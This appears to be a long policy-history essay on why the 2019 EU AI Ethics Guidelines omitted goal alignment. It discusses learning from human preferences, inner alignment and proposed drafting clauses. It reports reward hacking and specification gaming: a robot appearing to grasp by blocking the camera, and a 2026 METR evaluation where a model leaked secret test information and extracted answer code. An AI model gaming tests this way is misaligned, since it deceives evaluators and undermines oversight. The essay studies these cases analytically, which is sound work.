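If engineers can't write down what they want, people can show them by choosing between examples of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They used these choices to train a second program, the reward predictor, to estimate how good any behaviour was. The agent then learned to maximise the predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips.

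The predictor assigns each clip a total reward, *R*, and turns the difference between two clips into a probability that a person will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B))

The probability is 50% if the two totals are equal and about 73% if clip A is one unit ahead. Training adjusts the predictor so that these probabilities fit the choices people made, allowing for some careless answers.

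The method was cheap and worked surprisingly well. On simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained in the ordinary way with the true reward. Nobody knew how to write a formula for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of a typical Atari experiment at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the American minimum wage.

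"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" could measure success only on tasks that already had a true score to compare with. The backflip had no such score, so the paper provided videos and let readers judge. It acknowledged that tasks without a score are the ones where the method would be useful in practice. A company that trained its phone agent this way in 2019 would have had a better objective than call length, but still no guarantee that the objective was right.

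Agents can also exploit a learned reward. In one test, a program replaced the human judges and chose between clips by the game's true score, but it made all its comparisons at the start of training. The agent, which was playing Pong, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object had placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be holding it. The engineers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations by people and, in seven of nine games, beat a system that only imitated the demonstrations. Its agent also exploited the learned reward in some cases. Human feedback is a better proxy than the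 crude one it replaces, but someone still has to check whether the system does what people want or only appears to in a short clip.

### What nobody could check

By 2018 the subject also had a vocabulary that policymakers could have used. DeepMind's safety researchers divided it into specification (whether the system has the right objective), robustness (whether it keeps working under unexpected conditions) and assurance (whether people can monitor and control it). Robustness and assurance correspond fairly closely to the Guidelines' requirements on technical robustness and human oversight, but the Guidelines have no heading for specification. However, the division was only a way of sorting problems, and it included no way to measure how well anyone had specified an objective.

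*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the clearest account of what was missing. It appeared on 11 June 2019, three weeks after ministers adopted the OECD principles, so the drafters can't be blamed for not knowing it, but it shows how far specialists were from being able to verify a system's goals. The paper separated two problems. Outer alignment is getting the training objective to match what the designers want. The inner alignment problem arises when the trained system itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the training objective.

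"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so the agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and it gets a perfect score either way. The difference shows up only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

A tester can't tell the two agents apart using only red-door mazes, and one who doesn't suspect that colour matters has no reason to try a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues argued that whether a system pursues a goal, as they define it, depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs, and that the conditions under which training produces such systems were "very poorly understood". Their paper is an argument with toy examples, so it doesn't show that any product of 2019 had the problem, but it explains why good test results can't show what a system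 will pursue in untested conditions.

### Specification gaming in June 2026

Seven years later, specification gaming was still frequent enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how the testers scored the cheating.

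| How METR scores attempts that involve cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The higher ones have very little evidence behind them since, as The Decoder notes, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

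In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, but added that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. METR also counts using strategies that the task forbids as cheating, but a model that does this is breaking its instructions rather than following them too literally. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the text before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

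The testers could catch the model because they had written down what counted as solving a task and had ways of spotting attempts that didn't. The 2017 method of keeping a separate measure therefore still works, at least when the testers know what to look for. But METR also says it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less visibly, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This evidence suggests that a duty to test for specification gaming would not have gone out of date, though it doesn't make the choice of 2019 any worse than it was.

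### Three clauses the drafters might have considered

The clauses below are illustrations written with hindsight for comparison, and none comes from an official text. They omit the warning about AGI, which the expert group did debate. The value statement is a principle like those in both frameworks. The process duty and the outcome duty are testable requirements that differ in how much they require of a developer.

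- Value statement: "AI systems should pursue goals that match the intentions of the people responsible for them and respect the interests of the people they affect."
- Process duty: "Before releasing a system trained towards a measurable objective, its developer should record what the system is for, whose purpose that is, and which objective and proxies were used in training. The developer should test whether the system can do well on the objective while failing the purpose, using at least one measure that played no part in training. The developer should report failures, whether found before or after release, to those who deploy or oversee the system."
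- Outcome duty: "Developers should assure that the goals of their AI systems match human values."

| | Value statement | Process duty | Outcome duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody in particular | The developer | The developer |
| What counts as evidence | Not stated | The written record, test results and failure reports | Proof of what the system will pursue in any situation |
| Could anyone have shown a breach in 2019? | Only by argument | Yes, from the company's files | In flagrant cases, but nobody could have shown compliance |
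| Which products it reaches | All AI systems | Systems trained towards a measurable objective | All AI systems |

The value statement would have been the easiest to adopt, since it sets no requirement that a company could fail to meet. It would have given later drafters a term to develop. It doesn't settle whose goals take priority when a company and its customers want different things, but "fairness" is no more precise.

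The outcome duty would have been the worst of the three, although it sounds the strongest. A critic could show that the phone agent breaches it, because hanging up on customers matches almost nobody's values. But a company with a good phone agent could never have shown that it complied. Even if the agent had fixed the fault in a thousand calls, it might have behaved differently in the next thousand, or during a power cut. The term "human values" would have made compliance even harder to show, because people disagree about what those values are. A careless company could have claimed compliance at no risk where a careful one would have hesitated.

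The process duty requires a known party to do things that an outsider can verify. A company is in breach if it has no record of the purpose, or no measure apart from the training objective. The Guidelines were non-binding, so a breach would have caused embarrassment at most, as with every other requirement in them.

A weakness of this requirement is that an outsider can more easily verify that a test took place than that it was a good one. A company that doesn't want to find problems can choose a second measure that always agrees with the first. The broadband company, for example, might compare call length with the number of calls per hour, which rises automatically as calls get shorter. The completed file then becomes another proxy for alignment that companies can game. Auditors of all kinds face this difficulty, and they usually respond by asking for the reasons behind a test as well as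 its result.

The clause would also have covered many products, because almost any system that learns from data has a measurable objective, including spam filters. The drafters would have needed to limit it to systems whose failures matter, or to require more thorough testing when the stakes were higher. They could have written that in a sentence, though companies would certainly have argued over the thresholds.

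### The process duty applied to a video recommender

Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise watch time, the minutes people spend viewing. The figures in this example are invented.

The company first has to write down what the recommender is for. Suppose it writes "to help viewers find videos that they are glad to have watched". It records the training objective, predicted minutes watched, and notes that this is a proxy for viewers being glad. The engineers then have to list cases where minutes watched would be a poor measure of whether viewers are glad. A viewer may fall asleep while videos keep playing, sit through ten minutes of padding to find out how a story ends, or keep watching something that makes them angry. Writing this list takes an afternoon and requires no new science.

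The test needs a measure that the company hasn't used in training. The company could pick 5,000 random minutes of viewing and ask the viewers the next day whether the video was worth their time. With 5,000 answers, the percentage who say yes would be within one and a half points of the true figure in 95 surveys out of 100. The company would randomly assign viewers to either its current recommender or a new version trained harder on watch time, then run the survey on each group.

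Suppose people with the current version watch 40 minutes a day and call 70% of that time worthwhile, while people with the new version watch 50 minutes and call 55% worthwhile. Watch time rises by a quarter, but worthwhile time falls slightly, from 28 minutes to 27.5, and the time people regret almost doubles, from 12 minutes to 22.5. The new version would look like a clear success on the company's main chart while failing the purpose the company itself wrote down.

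The engineers should also check for the feedback loop that Amodei and colleagues described in advertising. Popular videos get more prominent places, which makes them more popular. If the company gives a small share of places to randomly chosen videos, it can measure how people respond to a video when the recommender hasn't promoted it. A large web company had the technical ability to do all of this in 2019.

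The survey also has problems, because many viewers won't answer and those who do may differ from the rest. People may also say they valued a documentary and regretted a comedy because that sounds better. If the company starts training the recommender on survey answers, the survey becomes a target and loses much of its value as a check, so the company needs another measure. The process duty therefore requires ongoing work.

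Reporting is harder still, because the company that develops the recommender also deploys it. A report to "those who deploy or oversee the system" may reach only a manager who is pleased with the watch-time figures, so the clause would have to name a recipient outside the company. The European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, a response to the consultation, had already proposed a European observatory for AI to which people could report incidents, on the model of the nuclear and aviation industries. The proposal would have worked well for reports of misaligned goals, although the federation wasn't writing about them.

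The company could also record a different purpose, such as "to keep people watching". The recommender's objective would then match its stated purpose, and the system would pass the test. The duty also requires the company to state whose purpose it is, so the company would at least have to admit in writing that the purpose is its own and not the viewers', and a consumer organisation could use that admission. To require more than this disclosure, the drafters would have had to specify whose intentions count, as the expert group had done in December 2018 when it wrote that recommenders should support users' own preferences.

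### Explicability was immature too

One objection is that these methods were too new for an official text. The gridworlds were toy environments, and nobody had agreed on how to test a real product for specification gaming.

The expert group didn't apply that standard to explicability. It made explicability one of its four principles and asked that people be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system has a decisive impact on their lives. Klöver and Fanta pointed out when the Guidelines appeared that it remained unclear how developers were to provide one while researchers were still looking for an acceptable solution. Sabine Köszegi, a member of the group, told them that the work had above all shown how much more research explainability needed.

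During the consultation, the European Humanist Federation told the expert group that research on explainable AI was "in its infancy", and concluded from the draft's account of that research that several requirements remained "laudable intentions". Yet it welcomed the principle and wanted it strengthened, so that companies would have to offer explanations as a rule and not only on request. The federation saw no contradiction in asking for something that nobody could yet fully deliver, and evidently neither did the expert group. Immature methods therefore can't have been a sufficient reason to leave alignment out, unless the group applied that standard selectively.

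A defender can better reply that people already wanted explicability. Klöver and Fanta mention decisions on social benefits and loans. Someone who is refused a loan knows that a decision went against her and that she needs the reasons to contest it. A viewer who loses an evening to bad videos isn't refused anything and may never connect the lost evening with the recommender's objective.

Explicability also had a basis in existing law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since May 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Many countries had long required officials to give reasons for their decisions, so the expert group was extending an existing idea to new technology. For alignment, the nearest equivalent was the consumer law requirement that goods be fit for their normal purpose, which lawmakers had written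 for ordinary products such as washing machines.

The reply explains well why explicability got in first, but it is only partly convincing as a defence of leaving alignment out. Badly chosen targets were already harming people, and the Humanist Federation had described a possible case. In 2015, researchers created 17,000 artificial user profiles and found that Google's advertising system showed women ads for lower-paid jobs than it showed men with similar qualifications. The federation said that the cause was hard to establish, but that men might have clicked more often on ads for the best-paid jobs and the system might have learned from this. If so, the system harmed the women who missed those ads by optimising for clicks when its users needed suitable jobs. These women counted as victims of discrimination because the harm fell along lines of sex. People whom a poor proxy harms at random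 have no such category to appeal to, so fewer organisations speak for them.

The legal difference matters more for the process duty than for the value statement. Without an existing law to extend, a detailed duty to test and report might have looked like the expert group's invention, and companies would have questioned its basis. A one-sentence principle doesn't need a basis in existing law, and neither "societal well-being" nor "the environment" was based on a data-protection article.

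### What the duty adds to "behave as intended"

An engineer might object that the process duty contains nothing new. In *AI and safety*, a November 2018 post to a mailing list for system safety specialists, Rob Alexander of the University of York mentioned DeepMind's distinction between the "ideal" specification, what people want, and the "revealed" one, what the system does (Alexander, 2018). He remarked that a gap between the two was not unique to machine learning, or even to software, and that machine learning only offered new ways to produce it.

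He was right, and engineers have long called closing the gap validation. Validation checks that a product does what its users need, while verification checks that it meets its specification. For anyone trained in validation, the process duty only states what is already good practice.

An alignment requirement changes more for developers who would otherwise check a system only against its specification. Once the broadband company has to write "the customer's fault is fixed" next to "call length", its engineers may well notice the mismatch between the two before any auditor does.

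The duty would not have suited every system, because it assumes that a developer can say what a system is for. That is easy for a phone agent and manageable for a recommender. In February 2019, two months before the Guidelines came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI could have documented that objective in one line, but the purpose would have been much harder to state, because people could use the model to write stories, summaries or fake news.

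## Whether naming alignment would have discredited the frameworks

Even a drafter who accepted that companies could test for badly chosen objectives might have voted against a clause on them because of how it would sound. By 2018, most people who had heard of AI with the wrong goals knew of it from warnings about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. If the frameworks had named alignment, readers might have thought they endorsed those warnings and trusted the rest of the text less. Officials might also have spent time on hypothetical systems while existing ones treated people unfairly. Both worries were reasonable in 2019, but they are much stronger objections to a warning about AGI than to a principle for ordinary systems.

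### Why alignment sounded like science fiction

Floridi's 2015 *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* described the people who fear superintelligence as a church with three dogmas, which are that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that people alive today must prevent this. Floridi agreed that a superintelligence would mean deep trouble if it appeared, but wrote that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would too. The idea contains no contradiction, he wrote, but neither does the idea that an unknown relative has just left you $10 million. He also argued that rapid growth in computing power proves little, since growth can level off. He quoted a joke from *The Economist* that farmed turkeys, which grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, will be as big as people in 150 years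 on present trends.

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years by being mistaken for a human in conversation. Floridi also bet against this, promising to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest of this kind, before 16 July 2018. No program had won it when the deadline passed, a few weeks after the Commission set up the expert group, so Floridi joined the group with a better forecasting record than the optimists he had mocked.

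Other academics held similar views. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) cited Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying that many researchers placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In *AI Dangers* (2017), Dubhashi and Lappin accepted that machine learning had dramatically improved speech and image recognition, but called the jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful".

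A speculative text had also already backfired in the EU. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots which mentioned that AI might one day surpass human intellect. It asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with legal responsibilities. In April 2018, more than 150 experts objected in an open letter that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. In the textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2019) likewise blamed the idea on a "science-fiction-like extrapolation" of what AI could do. The critics were attacking a proposed change in the law, which invites much more criticism than a sentence of caution. But a member of the expert group who remembered the letter had good reason to keep anything similar out of the Guidelines.

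Even people who worked on extreme risks worried about how the subject came across. In its response to the December draft, CSER told the group that both the "robot apocalypse" story and the opposite story of a boom through automation had obvious shortcomings. It suggested describing AI as a "dual-use" technology, one that can be used for good and bad purposes.

The need for consensus made the problem worse. The members had already spent more time on AGI than on anything else, and two had reportedly threatened to leave over it. A member who then proposed a principle about systems' goals would have had to convince the sceptics that it wasn't the AGI warning under another name. The sceptics could reasonably have suspected that supporters of the warning would later cite the principle as official recognition of their concern, and that suspicion could have blocked a sensible clause however it was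 worded. This is the strongest argument for leaving alignment out, and it doesn't depend on whether the sceptics were right about AGI.

### What Floridi and Dignum wrote about goals

The two scholars who reportedly threatened to walk out had objected to superintelligence in print, but their writings are compatible with a principle about the goals of ordinary software. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 *Aeon* essay, Floridi used the chatbot Tay to show how far real AI was from the machines people feared. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and expected it to get smarter by talking to people. Within hours it was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft removed it after 16 hours. Floridi compared Tay to kitchen paper because it soaked up the nasty messages people sent it.

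He was right that Tay needed no mind of its own to go wrong, and this also makes it a good example of misalignment. Microsoft wanted a chatbot that made good conversation and built one that learned to copy its users. Floridi's general view of technology is also compatible with concern about alignment. In the 2015 article he wrote that machines outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", and that the thing to fear is human stupidity. The broadband company's phone agent isn't clever either, and it hangs up on customers because people chose a stupid target for it. Floridi never drew this conclusion about alignment, but he could have endorsed a principle on goals without retracting anything he had written.

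Dignum came even closer. She says at the start of her book that it is about the present and doesn't focus on superintelligence, but on the same page she quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they "really desire". Researchers often cite this sentence as the original statement of the alignment problem. She also uses it in her preface, where she raises the question of whose intentions count by asking who "we" are, and answers that it means everyone AI affects.

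Dignum dated the preface May 2019, a month after the Guidelines came out, so it is good evidence of what she thought while the group was drafting them. In an earlier article, also called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2017) had already asked for design methods to ensure that systems uphold human values. Umeå University, where she teaches, quotes her as wanting AI systems that are "aligned with human values".

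She might still have objected to an alignment clause for a different reason. In her book, she insists that responsibility can never lie with an AI system because it is an artefact, and that people must answer for what it does. A principle that begins "AI systems should pursue goals" sounds as if it gives the duty to the machine. A drafter could have met this objection by addressing the principle to developers, as the process duty does.

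### Low odds and high stakes

Metzinger had made the opposing case in a lecture to the European Parliament in October 2017. *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018) included a version of his proposals, so the other members could have read them before they started drafting. He discussed artificial consciousness, which might lead to machines that suffer and have no political representation.

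Metzinger's later and longer version, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, explains the reasoning more fully. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he thinks it unethical to run incalculable risks of that size. He wants a global ban until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating conscious machines. He complains that political institutions typically dismiss such dangers as "mere science fiction". He ends with two rules from a paper by the Effective Altruism Foundation. The first is that expensive precautions can be worthwhile even when a risk is improbable, if enough is at stake. The second is that nobody should be too confident either way where experts disagree.

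An example with invented numbers shows why this argument appeals to people. Suppose a drafter believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AGI with the wrong goals will one day kill everyone. She also believes that adding one sentence to the Guidelines would prompt enough research to cut that risk by a thousandth of its size. By her estimates, the sentence has a one in a million chance of saving humanity. With 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is an expected 7,700 lives saved.

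But the same calculation works for any threat someone can imagine, which is the point of Floridi's remark about the Four Horsemen. If high stakes were enough, the Guidelines would also have had to cover alien invasion. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) states the principle more carefully, saying that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. A risk must still clear that lower bar with some evidence, such as a plausible mechanism or the judgement of people who know the field. The members therefore needed to know whether misaligned AGI was merely unlikely or, like the Four Horsemen, had no such evidence behind it.

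Metzinger's argument mostly supports a warning, since a principle about phone agents can be justified without appealing to tiny probabilities. But in the later version's section on social cohesion, he also warns that the makers of "any AI" could harm society indirectly by giving it the wrong reward function, even by accident. That includes video recommenders and phone agents. He published this version after the Guidelines, so it doesn't show that he proposed such a clause to the group. It does show that the group's loudest advocate of long-term caution and its reported opponents could all have supported a principle on objectives, each for their own reasons.

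Leaving the risks out damaged the Guidelines' credibility too. Metzinger accused the group of pretending "to know things that nobody really knows" in a newspaper article published on the same day as the Guidelines, extracts of which are in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Häggström recommended the article to his readers and agreed with its charge of ethical whitewashing. The group's leaders could reasonably judge that losing Metzinger's approval would do less harm than losing two of Europe's best-known AI ethicists, but that is a political judgement and little evidence about the risk.

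### What AI researchers believed

The drafters had some data on expert opinion. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction), and a larger chance that it would be good.

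The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. But when asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they answered 122 years. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, so the researchers evidently didn't have stable views about dates. The exact value of their 5% estimate deserves the same suspicion, but the estimate is better evidence that people in the field didn't regard the danger as absurd.

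The survey also asked some respondents about alignment itself, using an argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values if that raises the objective even slightly. People may care about one of those other things. The phone agent does this when it leaves faults unfixed to keep calls short.

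Seven in ten respondents called this at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said it wasn't a real problem. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and under 10% thought it more valuable. Members of the expert group could have quoted this survey either to argue for naming the problem or to argue for putting other things first. Russell's argument was about highly advanced AI, so the low priority may partly reflect the belief that such systems were decades away.

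Etzioni's 2016 survey, the source of his remark about the horizon, gives a similar picture. Of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years off and 25% thought it would never come. Etzioni combined the two answers and reported that over 92% placed it beyond the horizon. That is fair as a statement about urgency, but someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years should want different guidelines from someone who thinks it will never come, particularly in a document meant to be updated. Most of these experts would have agreed with the members of the group who called AGI remote, but only a quarter would have agreed with those who said it would never exist.

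A second large survey came too late to inform the drafters. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at the same two conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 524 (17%) replied and that 68% of them wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with about half in 2016. Both surveys defined safety broadly, so the increase may have little to do with alignment. People with strong views on safety may also have been more willing to answer. But if the drafters feared that machine learning researchers would laugh at a sentence on systems' goals, neither survey supports that fear.

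### Frameworks that did name alignment or AGI

Several other bodies named alignment or AGI in their texts between 2017 and 2019. The closest thing to a test of the credibility argument is what happened to those texts.

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Under Principle 10, headed "Value Alignment", highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Other principles deal with superintelligence and self-improving AI. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the list, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and has long been sceptical of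 talk about AI doom.

Other professional bodies took the list seriously, even when they criticised it. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) reviewed it for the Federation of German Scientists in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* and gave its long-term problems a separate section. Floridi and Dignum also drew on it for the AI4People synthesis, as the High-Level Expert Group on AI noted in its December draft. Floridi and Dignum evidently didn't think that using a list that included superintelligence would discredit their work, although they left its language on superintelligence out of their five principles.

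Principle 10 imposed no obligation on anyone. It doesn't specify who must provide the assurance or how, and, as with the outcome duty, nobody in 2017 could have shown that they complied. A laboratory could sign it and remain in good standing without changing anything.

In August 2018, four months before the expert group published its draft, California's legislature unanimously passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles. Elected politicians in the AI industry's home state had thus endorsed value alignment without any noticeable embarrassment. But the resolution only expressed support for the principles as guiding values and had no legal force. In the same weeks, the legislature also passed a binding law against bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. Legislators could easily picture that harm and say who was responsible for it, while the alignment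 principle contained nothing comparable for them to enforce.

The IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers, is the most informative case. It published drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and 2017, both with a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The AI4People synthesis drew on the second draft, but only on its general principles. The final edition, published on 25 March 2019, two weeks before the Guidelines, has no chapter on AGI. The IEEE, which needed no government's permission, thus made much the same decision as the expert group that spring.

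But the IEEE kept a chapter on embedding values in autonomous systems. One of its eight general principles, "Effectiveness", also required creators and operators to provide evidence of a system's "fitness for purpose". That is close to a principle of goal alignment, and it doesn't sound like science fiction. Under it, the broadband company would have had to show that its agent fixes faults. The principle was voluntary, but the IEEE went on to develop standards from the project. One of them, IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for asking the people affected by a system what they value and turning their answers into design requirements. Companies can choose whether to follow it, and outsiders can check whether they have.

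The remaining case is China, where the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, three days after ministers adopted the OECD's. Leading universities and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent backed the Beijing principles. One principle is that AI should conform to human values. Another, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. In June, an expert committee of the national government published its own principles, which also called for research into the risks of more advanced AI. Neither text was enforceable, but they show that a document could mention AGI alongside privacy and fairness and be taken seriously by companies and officials.

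These cases weaken the claim that naming alignment was bound to discredit a framework. They don't refute it, because none of these bodies had to secure agreement in the way the expert group did. The Future of Life Institute chose whom to invite. The IEEE's volunteers didn't need the consent of any company or ministry. California's legislators could support the principles in general without negotiating over each one. The expert group had to satisfy 52 people from industry, universities and civil society, any of whom could refuse to sign, while the OECD needed the agreement of its 36 member governments. Losing that support would have threatened either framework more than ridicule from outsiders.

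The expert group's December draft also served as a small, unintended test. It mentioned both AGI and "alignment with human values", and the public could read it for six weeks. Commenters argued about the passage, but the participants' accounts don't suggest that anyone dismissed the whole document because of it.

### Whether long-term risks crowd out present ones

The worry about distraction was easy to understand in 2018. That year, Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that identify a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. This was a measured failure in products already on sale. Floridi had called the fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" and a "rich-world preoccupation", and contrasted it with famine, financial crises and environmental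 disasters. Years later, in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he called such scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible".

More recent critics have made a milder case. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch say they take long-term risks seriously, but that AGI receives "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues for dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. These arguments no longer depend on superintelligence being a fantasy, but they do assume that attention is so scarce that giving more to one risk means giving less to another.

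Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All then rated their worry about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic ones.

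The experiments were large and preregistered, so they are good evidence about how the public reacts to headlines, but they are weaker evidence about the drafters. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee can't discuss two things at once. Also, when the experiments were run, millions of people used chatbots and newspapers regularly covered their faults, so a few headlines may not have dislodged concerns the participants already held. Readers in 2019 knew less about either kind of risk. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how worried people were, not whether they would still trust a document that mentioned extinction.

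There is more direct evidence about the expert group itself, and it favours the sceptics. The members argued about AGI to the very end and ran out of time to try out their practical questions. Nobody can say whether they would have tried them out if they had dropped the subject, but it clearly took time that the rest of the document needed.

The evidence gives much weaker support for leaving out a principle on the goals of existing systems. Such a principle would have directed attention to the harms that worried the critics. A hiring system that favours men and an advertising system that shows women worse-paid jobs both select for something their makers didn't intend, so an official who asked what they were selecting for would have been investigating discrimination.

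### Wording that both camps could have signed

Some researchers thought that people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI disagreed less than they supposed. In January 2019, while the expert group's consultation was still open, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the split was a mistake, because work on one set of concerns often helps with the other. Methods for making today's systems explainable or reliable may be needed even more for later ones, and the rules that governments adopt early will influence how they treat later systems.

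In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone explained why the split between near- and long-term issues had been so confusing. People who call an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced technology, that its effects lie far in the future, that it is uncertain, or that it would be extreme. These features often go together in discussions of superintelligence, but a goal alignment problem need not have any of them. The phone agent uses existing technology and does harm now, and that harm is well understood and fairly minor. A self-improving AGI that loses its original goals would have all four features. The expert group's footnote described only the AGI case, and the group's members argued about goal alignment as though every case were like it.

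In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Maas and Stix, who coordinated the expert group after Smuha, proposed a way of drafting that avoids such disputes. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had noticed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one for the species' own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine. Similarly, one member of the expert group could have accepted a principle on systems' goals because people choose bad targets for simple machines, and another out of concern about more complex machines in the future.

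An agreement of this kind postpones a disagreement, which can return as soon as someone has to apply the text to a new case. If a later committee had needed to decide how much testing the principle required, members who feared AGI would have wanted far more than those who had phone agents in mind. Vague wording can also lose its content during negotiation. This had already happened to the expert group's compromise on AGI, which everyone could sign but which gave developers nothing to do.

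A principle for current systems would have had better prospects, because the two camps already agreed on the facts behind it. Nobody disputed that Microsoft had built Tay or that it had gone wrong. The papers from 2020 and 2021 came too late to help, but the technique they described was decades old and routinely used by lawyers and diplomats. The group would mainly have had to choose ordinary engineering language, such as "fitness for purpose", over "alignment with human values", which invited the association with superintelligence. The IEEE's finished text came out six days after the group's last meeting, but the group didn't have to wait for it, because one of its members, the roboticist Raja Chatila, chaired the IEEE initiative.

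## From the Guidelines to the first drafts of the AI Act, 2019–2022

The Guidelines were not binding, so leaving out goal alignment mattered mainly if lawmakers copied their list of requirements. On 8 April 2019, the day the expert group published the Guidelines, the Commission adopted a formal policy statement welcoming all seven requirements. In April 2021 it proposed a binding law, the AI Act, which turned most of the seven into legal duties. But those duties did not apply to a company that sold a large language model without saying what it was for. The 2019 omission may explain why the proposal had no heading on systems' goals, but it probably did not cause the gap for general-purpose models.

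### The White Paper of February 2020

Smuha recounts that in June 2019, in its second report, the expert group asked lawmakers to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. It also asked them to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" at the end of the Guidelines. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office.

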